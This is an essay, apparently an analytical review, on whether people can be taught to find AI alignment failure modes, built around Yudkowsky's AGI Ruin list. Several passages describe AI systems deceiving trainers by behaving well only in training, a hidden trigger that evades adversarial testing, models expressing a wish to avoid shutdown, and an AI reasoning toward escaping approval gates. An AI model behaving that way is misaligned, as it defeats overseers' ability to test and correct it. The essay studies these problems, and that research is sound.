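The method they learned, called Center of Gravity, comes from the military. The user first writes down what the organization is trying to achieve and everything it relies on to do so. The user then identifies the one asset that all the others depend on, what that asset does, and what it needs in order to do it. For each need, the user asks what would make it stop working and who or what could cause that, and then plans how to prevent it.

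Training took two hours. In the first hour, an instructor worked through the method using the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* as an example, and the employees then tried it together on an imaginary online shop. The researchers avoided examples from the city's own systems to avoid suggesting answers. In the second hour, each employee applied the method to their own job while an interviewer repeated their ideas back but added none.

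The employees took 37 minutes on average and produced 147 proposals between them. By their own account, 33 percent of these were new, 31 percent improved on something the city already did, and 36 percent were already in place. Twelve of the 25 said they had discovered something about their systems that they had never considered. Four realized that their work depended on personal relationships that could end with a change of government. Two senior managers judged that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats they identified, although only 16 plans had enough detail to carry out immediately. Education and experience made no significant difference to the managers' ratings.

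Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 said they were using ideas from the training in their daily work, although the researchers had left and no one was reminding them. Seven used the method to assess risks continually, whereas staff had previously done so mostly during audits.

Stevens and colleagues also looked at the city's records for the first 120 days. Attackers abroad tried to get into seven accounts with special privileges, and five of the attempts failed at a second login step that the city had introduced because of the training. In a one-day program, outsiders invited to look for flaws in a public website found three. New monitoring software on 1,331 machines detected 541 attempted intrusions.

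The last figure, though the most impressive, is probably the least informative about the employees' thinking. It mostly reflects how often attackers targeted those machines, and the software would have given the same result whatever the reason for installing it. The employees had volunteered, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement might have come from giving experienced staff two hours to think about security and managers who would listen. Many of their proposals were also standard precautions, such as the second login step, which the city had not adopted on those accounts despite following official guidelines.

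Even so, this is evidence that people who don't raise a problem on their own can still do useful work on it once prompted. The employees had worked around these weaknesses for years, and they found many of them in under an hour once given a general method that contained no answers. The result is less relevant to deep security, because most of the proposals added a protection and few redesigned anything.

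### Thirteen defenses that failed

The strongest case for Yudkowsky comes from researchers who already had good written advice about how their work would fail. An image classifier is an AI model that identifies what is in a picture. An attacker can make it misidentify a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have published many defenses, and other researchers have broken most of those they examined closely. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fully or partly defeated seven of nine defenses accepted at one major conference. The next year, Carlini and others published detailed guidance on how to test a defense, which included assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works and will adapt to it.

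In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry examined 13 more defenses from leading conferences and defeated all of them. Most of the defenses' inventors knew about the advice and had tried to design attacks suited to their own work, but those attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defense. When the attacks failed, the inventors took this as a sign that the defense was sound. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all 13 and that testers have to tailor their attack to each defense.

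This looks a lot like patching. Experts published an explanation of a type of failure, and capable people read it and then made a new version of the same mistake. Carlini helped write all three papers, which suggests that few people had the skill. But we can't conclude from the 13 defenses that their inventors were unable to absorb the advice, for two reasons.

Researchers who invented defenses had little incentive to test them well. A researcher could publish after trying a plausible attack that failed, but finding one that broke his defense would leave him without a paper. Reviewers could see that he had tested the defense, but checking whether the test was any good would have taken them a lot of work.

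Published papers also leave out people who followed the advice, found that their defense failed and dropped it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 teams each devise a defense that doesn't work. Eighty test it properly and drop it, while the other 20 test it badly and publish. An expert could then break all 20 published defenses even though four-fifths of the teams understood the guidance. Nobody knows the real proportion. Tramèr and colleagues also chose the 13 defenses to illustrate a variety of approaches, so their result is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail.

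A fairer test would have the same inventors attack somebody else's defense, with a reward for breaking it. If they succeeded, the problem would be mostly incentives. The students at New York University were in roughly that position when they attacked their classmates' programs, and their success rates still ranged from 23 to 92 percent. Ability therefore seems to vary widely even among people who want to find the flaw, at least among students who have a week.

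The inventors may also have had advice but no practice. *AI Security Literacy* (2026), a proposal for teaching the subject in schools, notes that rigorous testing of this kind is done almost entirely at the expert level, and that the nearest classroom project has learners fool a model but not defend it or evaluate a defense. Informal practice seems uncommon too. Computer security students often learn from capture-the-flag contests, in which they break into deliberately flawed systems, but none of the people surveyed for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) mentioned using such contests to learn about attacks on AI models. The failure of written guidance is therefore weak evidence of what coaching could do.

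The case shows that even a good list of known failures doesn't stop experts from publishing work that fails in a similar way, which supports the moderate claim. It also shows how important it is that someone can prove the failure. Tramèr and colleagues could do this by running their attacks, and the inventors of the next defense could learn from the result.

### Noticing when nobody asks

Teachers can apparently train people to search for flaws when asked, which is one half of the mindset. The main evidence is the New York study of experienced staff examining systems they knew well. Researchers have hardly measured the other half, noticing flaws unprompted. They have hardly measured deep security either, since only the New York University class had its defenses scored against a large number of attacks.

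Part of the reason is that flaws nobody thought of are hard to count. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), students analyzed a home monitoring system using STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. The researchers measured how many correct threats each team found and what share of its suggestions were correct, but not how many threats it missed. A team that found five obvious threats could therefore score well even if it overlooked the one that mattered, and for alignment the missed threat is the important one.

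Researchers have also relied heavily on what people say they will do. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), people used AI agents that came under simulated attack. In two of the groups, more than 90 percent of those who noticed the attack said they would be more careful in future. The researchers recommend a "security flight simulator" in which users can learn from failure, a sensible idea that resembles the hands-on practice that 24 of the 25 New York employees said had helped them more than the class. But the people who noticed the attack were probably more alert to begin with, and the intentions they stated right after it may not last.

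The best hint that training can affect whether people notice problems unprompted still comes from the 20 New York employees who said they were using the method a month later. They had learned to ask themselves, without an instructor, what would make something stop working. If that habit lasts and spreads to unfamiliar systems, much of the difference between prompted and unprompted people would depend on whether someone had taught them to prompt themselves. But the evidence is self-reported, and the employees walked past a wall every day that colleagues had turned into a board of urgent security tasks, which may have prompted them.

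Naiakshina's method could provide a better measurement. Researchers could train half of a group of developers, wait six months, and hire all of them through an unrelated company for a job whose description never mentions security. Comparing how many trained and untrained developers hash the passwords would show whether the training had changed what they do unasked. In a harder version, researchers would give them a system with a flaw the training never covered.

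## How alignment researchers came to know the failure modes

Alignment is a young field, and its members have argued in public since around 2000, mostly on mailing lists and web forums. The record of those arguments gives some idea of who found the problems, how long it took, and what people did after learning of a problem from someone else. Nobody has run an experiment that randomly assigned future researchers either to be told about failure modes or to look for them alone.

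### Earlier versions of the list

In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, Evan Hubinger, who then worked at MIRI, called it "ridiculously unfair" to blame others for not writing the list first. He argued that every overview of AI safety includes some ideas and omits others, so nobody else would have published the same selection. But he was confident that each core technical idea in the list had already appeared in writing by him, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant.

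Hubinger went through all 36 technical points, set aside three as answers to particular bad plans, and cited earlier writing for the rest. He traced about a quarter of the points to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on which he was lead author. It explains how training an AI to score well on one measure can produce a system with a different goal, which may then behave well during training so that nobody changes it. Other points came from Ngo's 2020 introduction to AI safety and from a 2021 report by Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows.

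To check his matches, Hubinger picked three points at random and quoted the earlier passages. Another commenter compared these with the list:

- Point 14 is that some problems may appear only once an AI has a real chance to overpower its makers. Hubinger's paper does mention that a deceptive system might watch for such a chance.
- Point 15 is that fast gains in ability may break many safety properties at once. The passage from Ngo argues that fast gains are likely and would leave people less time to react, but does not make the connection to safety properties.
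- Point 32 is that an AI can't become powerful just by imitating human writing, unless it does some potentially dangerous thinking of its own. Hubinger's passage is about whether AI trained by imitation could compete with other kinds.

The commenter mostly accepted the first two matches but thought the third was poor. Three points are too few for an estimate, and a longer search might have found closer passages. Still, Hubinger probably overstated things in saying that people had already published every core idea, though they had clearly published many.

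Yudkowsky then invited Hubinger to name difficulties that the list had left out, with bonus points for any that Yudkowsky had not invented. Hubinger posted five "off the top of my head". One of them concerns adversarial training, in which researchers search for situations where an AI misbehaves and train it to behave well in them. This can fail because some things are far easier to recognize than to produce. A computer can quickly check that two prime numbers multiply to a particular thousand-digit number, but nobody has a practical way to find the primes from the number. A deceptive AI could therefore behave well until it sees those two primes. Researchers who don't know the primes can't stage that situation, so they could test the AI in millions of others and never see it misbehave.

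Yudkowsky encouraged Hubinger to turn the five difficulties into a longer post, but said that he had been trying to list more central ones. He then issued his challenge to readers about corrigibility. Which difficulties are central depends partly on judgment, and Hubinger had already said that every overview reflects its writer's view of what matters.

Christiano pointed out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that ARC's report also contains difficulties not on Yudkowsky's list. One of them affects a plan to make an AI honest by penalizing slow answers, in the hope that telling the truth takes less computation than working out a convincing lie. But the AI may answer questions by first searching for a method that works, and the search takes time too. To save time, it may settle for a method that is quick to find but slow to run, and the penalty then no longer favors honesty.

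One of Hubinger's five is nearly the same problem, which he summarizes by saying that the fastest way to search for algorithms isn't to search for the fastest algorithm. The two men probably did not find it independently, since Hubinger cited ARC's report. But at least two researchers other than Yudkowsky understood this fairly subtle failure mode, and it is not on Yudkowsky's list.

### Whether this work was prompted

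Vaniver, the commenter who had objected to the phrase "null string", defended Yudkowsky. Vaniver agreed that the list contained little unpublished material, but thought the real complaint was that nobody else was discovering new things to add. As Vaniver remembered it, even *Risks from Learned Optimization* was "prompted" and not written from scratch. Vaniver imagined Yudkowsky reading it and thinking that someone had made "demons" respectable enough to publish. "Demons" was an older name for unwanted goal-seeking systems that arise inside an AI during training. Hubinger also wrote his five extra difficulties in response to a direct request. Yudkowsky joked that much of the field was him "wearing various trenchcoats".

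This defense helps with the complaint that nobody else works unprompted, but it makes the strong claim harder to believe. If Hubinger and his co-authors learned of a key failure mode from Yudkowsky, they still worked out when training would be likely to produce a system with that failure and what might lead it to deceive its makers. If that was original research, people can do original research after being told the basic idea. If they found the idea without Yudkowsky, he was not the only person who could find it.

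A defender could reply that the paper only explained an old idea better, which would make the argument about what counts as original. It is important to be the first to suggest that a bridge might shake itself apart, but also to work out the wind speed at which it will happen. Yudkowsky's own list is open to the same objection, since Hubinger, Christiano and Vaniver all thought it mainly brought existing points together. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 survey of progress, uses the list as a baseline and calls it a well-known summary of the field. If a good summary shows that its writer can do core research, it seems unfair to dismiss a paper that develops one of the points in detail.

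The best candidate for an independent list comes from another commenter on the essay, who had usually been more pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In 2004, this commenter argued against MIRI's plan to build a safe AI, and later made a "somewhat similar" list of the sources of AI risk. But the 2004 argument appeared on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded, so even this commenter had probably read much of his work.

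People did not write everything down. Yudkowsky once told Bill Hibbard, whose 2001 proposal he had criticized, that he often couldn't quote the people he was arguing against because they had made their arguments in conversation or by email. Another participant in the field recalled learning a great deal from colleagues from the start, and not having held developed views for long before spending months talking to Christiano. When the members of a small group talk constantly, it may be impossible to establish who first thought of an idea, even though historians can often establish who published it first.

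### Yudkowsky's first proposals

Yudkowsky did not see the problems when he began. In the late 1990s he wanted to build a very capable AI quickly, and he expected it to work out for itself what was right. In 2008 he described in a series of autobiographical essays how he had changed his mind.

By 2000 Yudkowsky was thinking full-time about how to give an AI morals, but he treated this as a backup in case life turned out to have no meaning for the AI to discover. In 2001 he still had not admitted any important mistake in his 1997 strategy. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one of the 2008 essays, describes how he looked back in late 2002 and saw what his old proposals would have done, and how the doubts he had been pushing aside then came to him all at once. Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates the final realization to 2003, but by either date it took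 him at least five years.

*Rationality Reading Group*, which summarizes each essay in one line, suggests two reasons for the delay. Yudkowsky grew up so enthusiastic about technology that he took a very long time to consider that its dangers might outweigh its benefits. He was also good at defeating other people's ideas, and took this as a sign that his own were right.

An observer applying the standard of point 39 to Yudkowsky in 1999 would have put him among the people who do not notice lethal difficulties, which would have been a bad prediction. So if a newcomer today doesn't see the failure modes in the first month, or even the first few years, that is weak evidence about what they will be able to do later.

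His account fits the pessimistic side of point 39 in one respect. He eventually found the flaws in a plan he was strongly attached to, which is difficult, and apparently did so without anyone arguing him out of it. But he was working on the subject full-time, and most of the people he has found disappointing have probably never spent five years on it. A mistaken belief seems to have held him back, not a lack of talent. A teacher who had challenged that belief in 1997 might have saved him some time, though he might not have listened.

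All of this comes from Yudkowsky's own memory, several years later. Because it is one person's history, it can show that someone may reach these conclusions with little help, but not how many people would, given the same time and interest.

### People who learned of the problems from others

The main evidence that an understanding of alignment can't be taught is still Yudkowsky's failure to train a replacement for himself. But that was a demanding goal, and someone who fails at it may have trained several capable researchers.

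Nate Soares came to alignment largely by reading about it. In a 2014 essay, he recalled spending years on plans to reform government before reading about AI changed his priorities. That year he left a job at Google and joined MIRI. He was the lead author of *Corrigibility* (2015), which looks for a way to build an AI that neither prevents people from pressing its off switch nor tricks them into pressing it, and that builds the same behavior into any other AI it creates. The paper examines several proposals and shows that none meets all of these requirements.

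This was original work on finding flaws in safety plans, by someone who had learned of the basic problem from others. But Yudkowsky was a co-author, and an outsider can't tell who contributed what. He also said in 2022 that he still had no replacement, so he evidently did not regard Soares as a full one.

Hibbard is a rarer case because he publicly changed his mind about his own proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he acknowledged that an AI rewarded for giving people long-term satisfaction might alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as an example of a general problem that Marcus Hutter had set out in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in a later conference paper. Hibbard then wrote *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which he said superseded his earlier idea.

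Hibbard connected the flaw with a general problem that others had described and tried to design a system that avoided it, rather than just adding a rule against altering people. But this took him about a decade, and he never accepted Yudkowsky's objection about tiny smiling faces. Whether he understood the failure mode depends on which version of it is meant. Yudkowsky might say that Hibbard missed the main point, while Hibbard thought that he had found the real error and that Yudkowsky had identified a false one.

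Rohin Shah was the commenter on lc's reassessment who said he would not have come up with all of Christiano's arguments. According to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's 2026 interview with him, Shah has worked on AI safety since 2017 and leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. He also created the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarized other people's research, so he spent years learning from their work. He is the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors in 2019, also worked on it.

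Shah's experimental work is more relevant to whether he can find new failure modes than leading a team or writing a research plan, neither of which proves that ability. In 2022 he and his colleagues published examples of AI systems that learned the wrong goal although their training had rewarded the right behavior. In one, an AI learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the AI kept following it, even while losing points. Hubinger and others had already described this type of failure, but Shah's team found new instances that people could study.

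An exchange under Christiano's 2022 post bears more directly on point 41, which equates the ability to fix flaws in the list with the ability to write it. A reader, apparently Shah, agreed with almost everything in the post but listed several exceptions. One was Christiano's claim that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete well before it understood much of the world better than people do. Christiano agreed that the claim was wrong and retracted it. If the reader was Shah, someone who could not have produced all of the arguments still found a mistake in them that Christiano had missed. Point 41 is about a different document and more basic mistakes, but the exchange suggests that a person can be able to fix flaws in a set of arguments without being able to write it.

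Something similar happened with Yudkowsky's list. The commenter who made the comparison with climate research had privately written down their disagreements with the list before Christiano published his own. The commenter later compared the two sets of disagreements and found eleven points in common, including that Yudkowsky treated difficult proposals as hopeless. Two readers can share a mistake, especially if they have read the same blogs, and Yudkowsky would dispute most of the eleven points. Still, each had read the list and looked for what was wrong with it, which is roughly what he said required his own ability.

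### What one laboratory's researchers thought

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on each of the 43 points, and Victoria Krakovna (2022) reported the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Point 39 was among the four with the most disagreement. Most of the team did not think people had to come up with all of the arguments themselves to make progress. One member called the idea "wild" and thought every existing research field contradicted it.

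Some respondents had worked from short summaries, and Krakovna labelled point 39 "can't train people in security mindset". This is stronger than Yudkowsky's statement that he did not know how to train it. Another member noticed the difference and rated the point as unclear, because Yudkowsky had not said whether other people had the ability or were better at training it.

The team disagreed about point 41. One member mostly agreed with it, but thought that reading the list could be one of several things that together produce real alignment research. Another said they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had, but saw little use for the list except to shock people into action. Capable and overconfident researchers would both give the second answer.

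These eight people had an interest in the question, since Yudkowsky was in effect asking whether they could do their jobs. Their answers are better evidence about whether they had understood the list. They largely accepted several of its central technical points, including that training can give an AI a different goal from the one its makers chose, and that training has no reliable signal of whether an output is aligned. They disagreed more about what followed, often accepting a statement but not how much danger it implied. A reader who accepts the point but doubts the conclusion may not have absorbed the argument, or may have found a weakness in it.

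Krakovna later wrote that she had not repeated the survey, but expected the current team's answers to follow the same pattern or to have shifted somewhat toward disagreement. She had hoped other groups would run it too, but apparently none did.

### Training programs

Since 2022, many more people have entered the field through organized programs. One of the largest, MATS, pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months. In 2025 it reported that about 80 percent of its alumni from earlier years were still working on AI safety. This counts against the idea that almost nobody who is taught about the problems stays to work on them.

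The figure is less informative about original research, because a graduate who runs someone else's experiments counts the same as one who discovers a new failure mode. MATS also selects from a large pool of applicants, many of whom have already done some research, so some participants would have entered the field without it. A better study would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and have independent judges assess both groups' work several years later without knowing who had attended.

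Researchers who entered a field full of explanations have found failure modes that were not on the 2022 list. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained an AI model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AIs should enslave people. The result surprised them and many others in the field.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by experiment, whereas Yudkowsky wants people who can foresee a failure before anyone can safely observe it. He could also say that this failure is not central. But somebody had to think to ask a model trained on code about its views on humanity, and then recognize that the answers mattered. The security professionals whom Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed would probably call that monitoring and investigating. The case suggests that researchers who did not start from nothing can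 still notice new problems, at least when they have a system to examine.

### Whether finding the problems first made people more accurate

Perhaps only a few people can find failure modes unaided, but they are a poor guide for everyone else if many of the failures they predict are not real. The best recent evidence on their accuracy is from April 2026, when lc, who is not an alignment researcher, compared *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply with four years of progress. lc still agreed with most of Yudkowsky's list, but concluded that Christiano's predictions had held up better.

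In point 11, Yudkowsky doubts that developers could train an AI on millions of safe, cheap attempts at a task and then rely on it to do something powerful enough to protect the world. Christiano answered in 2022 that developers would probably train AI on smaller tasks with quick feedback and combine the resulting skills in large projects, with many people involved at first. lc thought this was a very good description of how companies were training and using AI by 2026.

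Other verdicts were more disputed. In point 8, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that learns to solve the problems its makers care about will also learn to solve others, just as an AI that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. lc replied that companies were spending billions of dollars to train particular skills, and that those skills improved much faster than the rest. Oliver Habryka objected that a model trained to be a good software engineer also becomes a good lawyer. Shah leaned toward lc's view but thought the dispute was hard to settle without numbers.

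Another commenter thought that lc had exaggerated the difference between the two men. Christiano had lost a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also recently put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40 percent. (His definition requires the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year.)

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 critique, called Yudkowsky's forecasting record "at best fairly mixed". Its writer later clarified that the main complaint was about confidence. In the early 2000s, supporters of a very fast takeoff had not addressed gaps in their arguments, and many people became more sympathetic to a slower takeoff after others published the counterarguments. So even someone unusually good at finding problems needed other people to find some of the problems in his own arguments.

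Christiano and Yudkowsky both came up with many of their own arguments, so comparing them can't show whether people who originate arguments are more accurate than people who learn them from others. Shah's case is more useful because he adopted Christiano's arguments. He says he would have predicted badly if he had deferred to his understanding of Yudkowsky's and MIRI's writing, which he had spent a lot of time reading. He had heard both sides from other people, and his accuracy depended on judging which arguments were better, which is a different skill from producing them and perhaps a more common one.

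lc's method also favors Christiano somewhat. It tests the parts of the list that seem to imply something about present AI models, while many of Yudkowsky's warnings are about systems more capable than their makers. One commenter suggested that danger could stay near zero through several generations of steadily improving models and then rise sharply with the next. In that case, four years of mostly manageable failures would say little about whether the worst ones are coming. Yudkowsky could also be wrong about the speed of progress and right about how a very capable AI would fail.

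In 2022, Christiano proposed a way to settle some of this. He argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions had twenty years of evidence behind them, they should help him predict the future better than people who don't share them. Christiano offered to make forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky thought would show this advantage, or to supply the questions himself, and guessed that Yudkowsky would do slightly worse than he would.

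## Attempts to test the claim, and whether it can be tested

Christiano's forecasts would have tested how well Yudkowsky understands the course of AI, but a person can forecast badly and still find failure modes that others miss. Yudkowsky offered a more direct test in June 2022, after Hubinger argued that other people could have written the List of Lethalities.

### The corrigibility challenge

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky challenged LessWrong readers to write a better list of corrigibility principles than his own before he published it in a day or so. These principles are design rules for an AI that does a single job without destroying the world. His list was for an installment of an online novel he was co-writing about a visitor from dath ilan, an invented civilization. In the novel, the principles belong to dath ilan's secret AI project, which has worked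 out how to build a limited AI in an emergency. Yudkowsky wrote the 2,169-word list in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky expected little from the exercise. He wrote that such tests persuade nobody, that he didn't really believe in them, and that he would fail many tests that other people built around what they found easy. That concession weakens point 41. Writing the list from scratch is a test he built around something he had managed to do, so by his own reasoning a good researcher might fail it.

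He also limited in advance what a good entry could show. He said he had invented all but two of the principles of this kind that he knew of. One exception was myopia, which means that an AI cares only about the near future. The other was quantilization, Jessica Taylor's idea that an AI should pick at random from its better options instead of taking the best. He added that ideas such as "low impact" had always seemed easy to propose and harder to solve. If so, proposing a dozen of them would not show much ability in either a reader or Yudkowsky.

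Jan Kulveit spent about 40 minutes on a list of 15 items, which he called unpolished. One item would make the AI unsure of its task, so that it asks people what they want. Another would penalize it for every step of reasoning. A third would plant tripwires, which are unrelated objects that the AI is heavily penalized for disturbing. One commenter called the list the "best list so far". Kulveit guessed that a capable writer could expand it to ten times the length in a few hours or days, but he saw no point in that. He would happily agree that nobody matches Yudkowsky at writing fiction about alignment, but he took the challenge to be about whether anyone else could invent the principles.

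Another entrant, who spent between an hour and a half and three hours, wanted the AI to stop and report an error at the first sign of trouble, and to avoid affecting or even thinking about anything outside a small region that excludes its user and hardware. Lauro Langosco wrote an entry before reading anyone else's, and included a rule against the AI cooperating with copies of itself. A much longer entry had little about the AI's goals and mostly described the building around it, with chips the AI can't reprogram and a network switch that drops unapproved messages.

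These are all safeguards, and Yudkowsky's claim is about noticing failures. The readers who criticized the entries came closer to showing that ability. Kulveit had suggested an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, and whose easiest way to do so is to finish its task. A commenter objected that a powerful AI with this goal might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild it. The plan for the building relied on people to approve each of the AI's proposals, and another commenter found a gap in it. The AI would do much of its thinking before submitting anything, and if it wanted to produce a good proposal, it would already have a reason to escape, since more books and computing power would help. Nobody had asked for these objections, although comment threads always invite some criticism.

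### How the lists compare

Yudkowsky's list, which *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces with a summary, has 16 principles. Five or six of Kulveit's items have fairly close counterparts in it. Both men want an AI that settles for a good enough solution, limits how hard it thinks, and thinks in terms people can follow. They also agree on myopia and low impact, but Yudkowsky had already mentioned both when he issued the challenge.

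Some of the other items conflict. Kulveit would leave the AI unsure whether it is in a simulation, presumably so that it behaves well in case its makers are watching. Yudkowsky would have the AI avoid modeling other minds at all, partly because an AI that wonders who might be simulating it could start acting on what it thinks hostile simulators want. Kulveit would also use a model of human values to oversee the AI, while Yudkowsky warns against building an AI that represents and pursues everything people value, because a single error that reversed its goals would make it work against them.

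A judge can't resolve these conflicts by counting matching items. The two men disagree about how a very capable AI would fail, and nobody can yet build one to find out.

*Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility* (Udell, 2022) reposted Yudkowsky's list on LessWrong in September 2022. In the comments, Thomas Kwa compared the list with the attempts by Kulveit and John Wentworth and thought most of the difference was taste. After talking to Yudkowsky, Kwa understood the basis for the list and found it "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though still with a large element of taste. Perhaps Yudkowsky passed on some understanding in that conversation, which would count against the strong claim. Or perhaps a list seems better after its author has explained it, which is a good reason to keep judges from talking to authors.

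Christiano had predicted that the outcome would depend on taste, and he thought the same about the List of Lethalities. He expected even participants to disagree about what counts as a useful contribution, and didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of corrigibility principles. He wrote instead about why corrigible behavior might be a natural category. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase while cleaning. It can tell the owner, clear up the pieces and keep quiet, make a weak attempt to hide what happened, or buy a similar vase and lie convincingly. The owner's rating falls over the first three options, then jumps for the fourth because the owner never finds out. Christiano takes this as a sign that honest and deceptive ways of earning a top rating differ in kind, although he doesn't claim to know how to keep an AI to the honest ones.

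One reader said this gave them a better intuition for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read. It was not a list of principles, so a judge following the challenge's rules would have had to ignore it.

### A contest with other judges

The final judges of a later contest, the AI Alignment Awards, were Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth rather than Yudkowsky. They were not complete outsiders, since Soares has long worked with Yudkowsky and Wentworth had taken part in the 2022 challenge. The contest offered prizes for new work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralization, which happens when an AI learns a different goal from the intended one, as with the AI that kept following its partner to the wrong spheres. The organizers received 118 submissions and awarded seven main prizes of between $5,000 and $16,000.

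Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for work on the shutdown problem, the off-switch puzzle from the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* by Soares and his co-authors. *Corrigibility* had shown that the puzzle is hard for an AI that always maximizes some expected score. Thornley proved that it remains hard under weaker assumptions, then looked for the assumption a designer could most safely drop. He proposed an AI that has no preference between being switched off at one time and at another.

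Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two reasonable requirements contradict each other. If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the AI should prefer the one with the higher expected score. And if one action scores better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI should prefer that action, even if the two differ in how likely they make shutdown. The following invented numbers show the conflict:

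| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 |

A scores better than B in both cases, so the AI should prefer A to B. B and C make shutdown equally likely, and B has the higher expected score (9 against 2), so it should prefer B to C. C scores better than D in both cases, so it should prefer C to D. D and A make shutdown equally likely, and D has the higher expected score (again 9 against 2), so it should prefer D to A. These preferences form a circle, so any proposed solution has to give up one of the two requirements. Anyone can check a result like this, whatever their taste, and Snyder suggests using the proof to find failure modes in proposed solutions.

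The contest provides some evidence against the strong claim. Thornley started from a published problem and extended the published theorems. Soares, who had led the earlier work and knows Yudkowsky's standards well, called the result "a great start". A defender of the claim could answer that Thornley would have noticed the shutdown problem without reading about it, and the contest can't show whether that is true.

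The contest is much weaker evidence about whether people can come up with such problems unprompted, because the organizers named the problems. Entrants did not have to look at an AI that seemed to work and wonder what it would do about its off switch. The entry that came closest to this was from Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who had language models write 154 sets of test questions about how such models behave. They found, among other things, that further training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. But Perez's team also knew roughly what kind of problem they were looking for.

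### Whether any test could count against it

Critics who call point 41 untestable have several different faults in mind, and most of them can be repaired.

Nobody who has read Yudkowsky's published list can show that they would have written it alone. But a tester can recruit newcomers who haven't read it, or ask people to find a new failure mode that its discoverer hasn't yet published.

Asking people to try is itself a prompt, and this problem is harder to avoid. Yudkowsky could have praised an entry to his challenge and still said that its writer had needed a challenge to produce it, much as Vaniver described Hubinger's 2019 paper as prompted. A tester can hide the request, as Naiakshina and her colleagues did when they hired developers without mentioning security. Even then, the tester has handed the participants a document to read, whereas Yudkowsky chose his subject and worked on it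 for years before he saw the danger. No experimenter can assign people to do that. This matters less for the moderate claim, because working alignment researchers already read safety plans as part of their job.

Yudkowsky also set the challenge, wrote the rival list and gave no rules for comparing the lists. Independent judges, including one nominated by Yudkowsky if he wished, could fix this if they agreed on scoring rules beforehand and didn't know who wrote each answer. The judges might still disagree about which failure modes are real. Christiano would then be right about taste, and Yudkowsky would also have no reliable way to tell who has the ability, even outside the test.

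The most serious fault is in the idea of truly absorbing a failure mode. When someone who learned the failure modes from others does good work, a defender can say that this person would have found them anyway, or that the work was not really core research. Nobody can test the first reply for a single person, but an experimenter can test it for groups, as in the estimate from Gick and Holyoak's students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of 100 untaught people spot a certain kind of flaw, and 45 of 100 people who have had a lesson do. If people were assigned to the two groups at random, about 30 of the 45 owe their success to the lesson, though nobody can say which 30.

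No test can settle the claim if its defender can reply afterwards that the work was not core research, so the defender needs to say in advance what would count. A test could start from the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky discusses two basic ideas: a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and most goals give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He says that readers who can't see for themselves why these ideas are true need a different introduction, so he evidently thinks that some introduction could bring them to see it. A tester could therefore ask such readers to explain the ideas in their own words and apply them to an unfamiliar system, which is close to Hills's account of understanding.

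Kwa suggested a similar exercise under Udell's post, in which people work out which failure modes each of Yudkowsky's principles guards against, judge how likely those failures are, and add some principles of their own. If a defender of the strong claim rejects every such measure, the claim might still be true, but then no evidence could support it either, including Yudkowsky's failure to train a replacement.

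### A fairer test

Researchers could recruit people with technical backgrounds who know little about alignment, give them a few safety plans, and record which flaws each person finds unaided. They would then randomly split a list of perhaps 12 failure modes, each with a different cause, into two halves. They would teach each participant only one half, varying which half between participants so that the result doesn't depend on one half being easier.

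Participants would be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first would hear an explanation of each of the six failure modes, with several examples. The second would spend an hour looking for flaws in plans that contain these failure modes, and then hear the same explanations. The third would spend the same total time learning how companies train AI systems, with no mention of how those systems go wrong.

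A few weeks later, all the participants would read new safety plans. Most would have a flaw from the half of the failure modes that was not taught. Someone who had learned about robots that fool their cameras might read a plan to test a model's honesty for a month and then release it, which fails if the model behaves well only during tests. Other plans would contain a taught failure mode in an unfamiliar setting. A few would have no known flaw, so that participants would gain nothing by objecting to every plan.

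The researchers would first give participants another task, such as summarizing each plan and estimating its cost, so that any flaws participants mentioned would be unprompted. They would then ask everyone to look for flaws. They would also have to prevent participants from using chatbots, since current models can list the standard failure modes in seconds.

To keep the judges from knowing which group wrote an answer, an assistant could first rewrite the answers in plain words, since anyone who writes "corrigibility" has probably had the lesson. At least two judges would then score every answer and report how often they agreed. They would give more credit for identifying the cause of a failure than for describing one instance, and full credit for a real flaw that the researchers had not planted.

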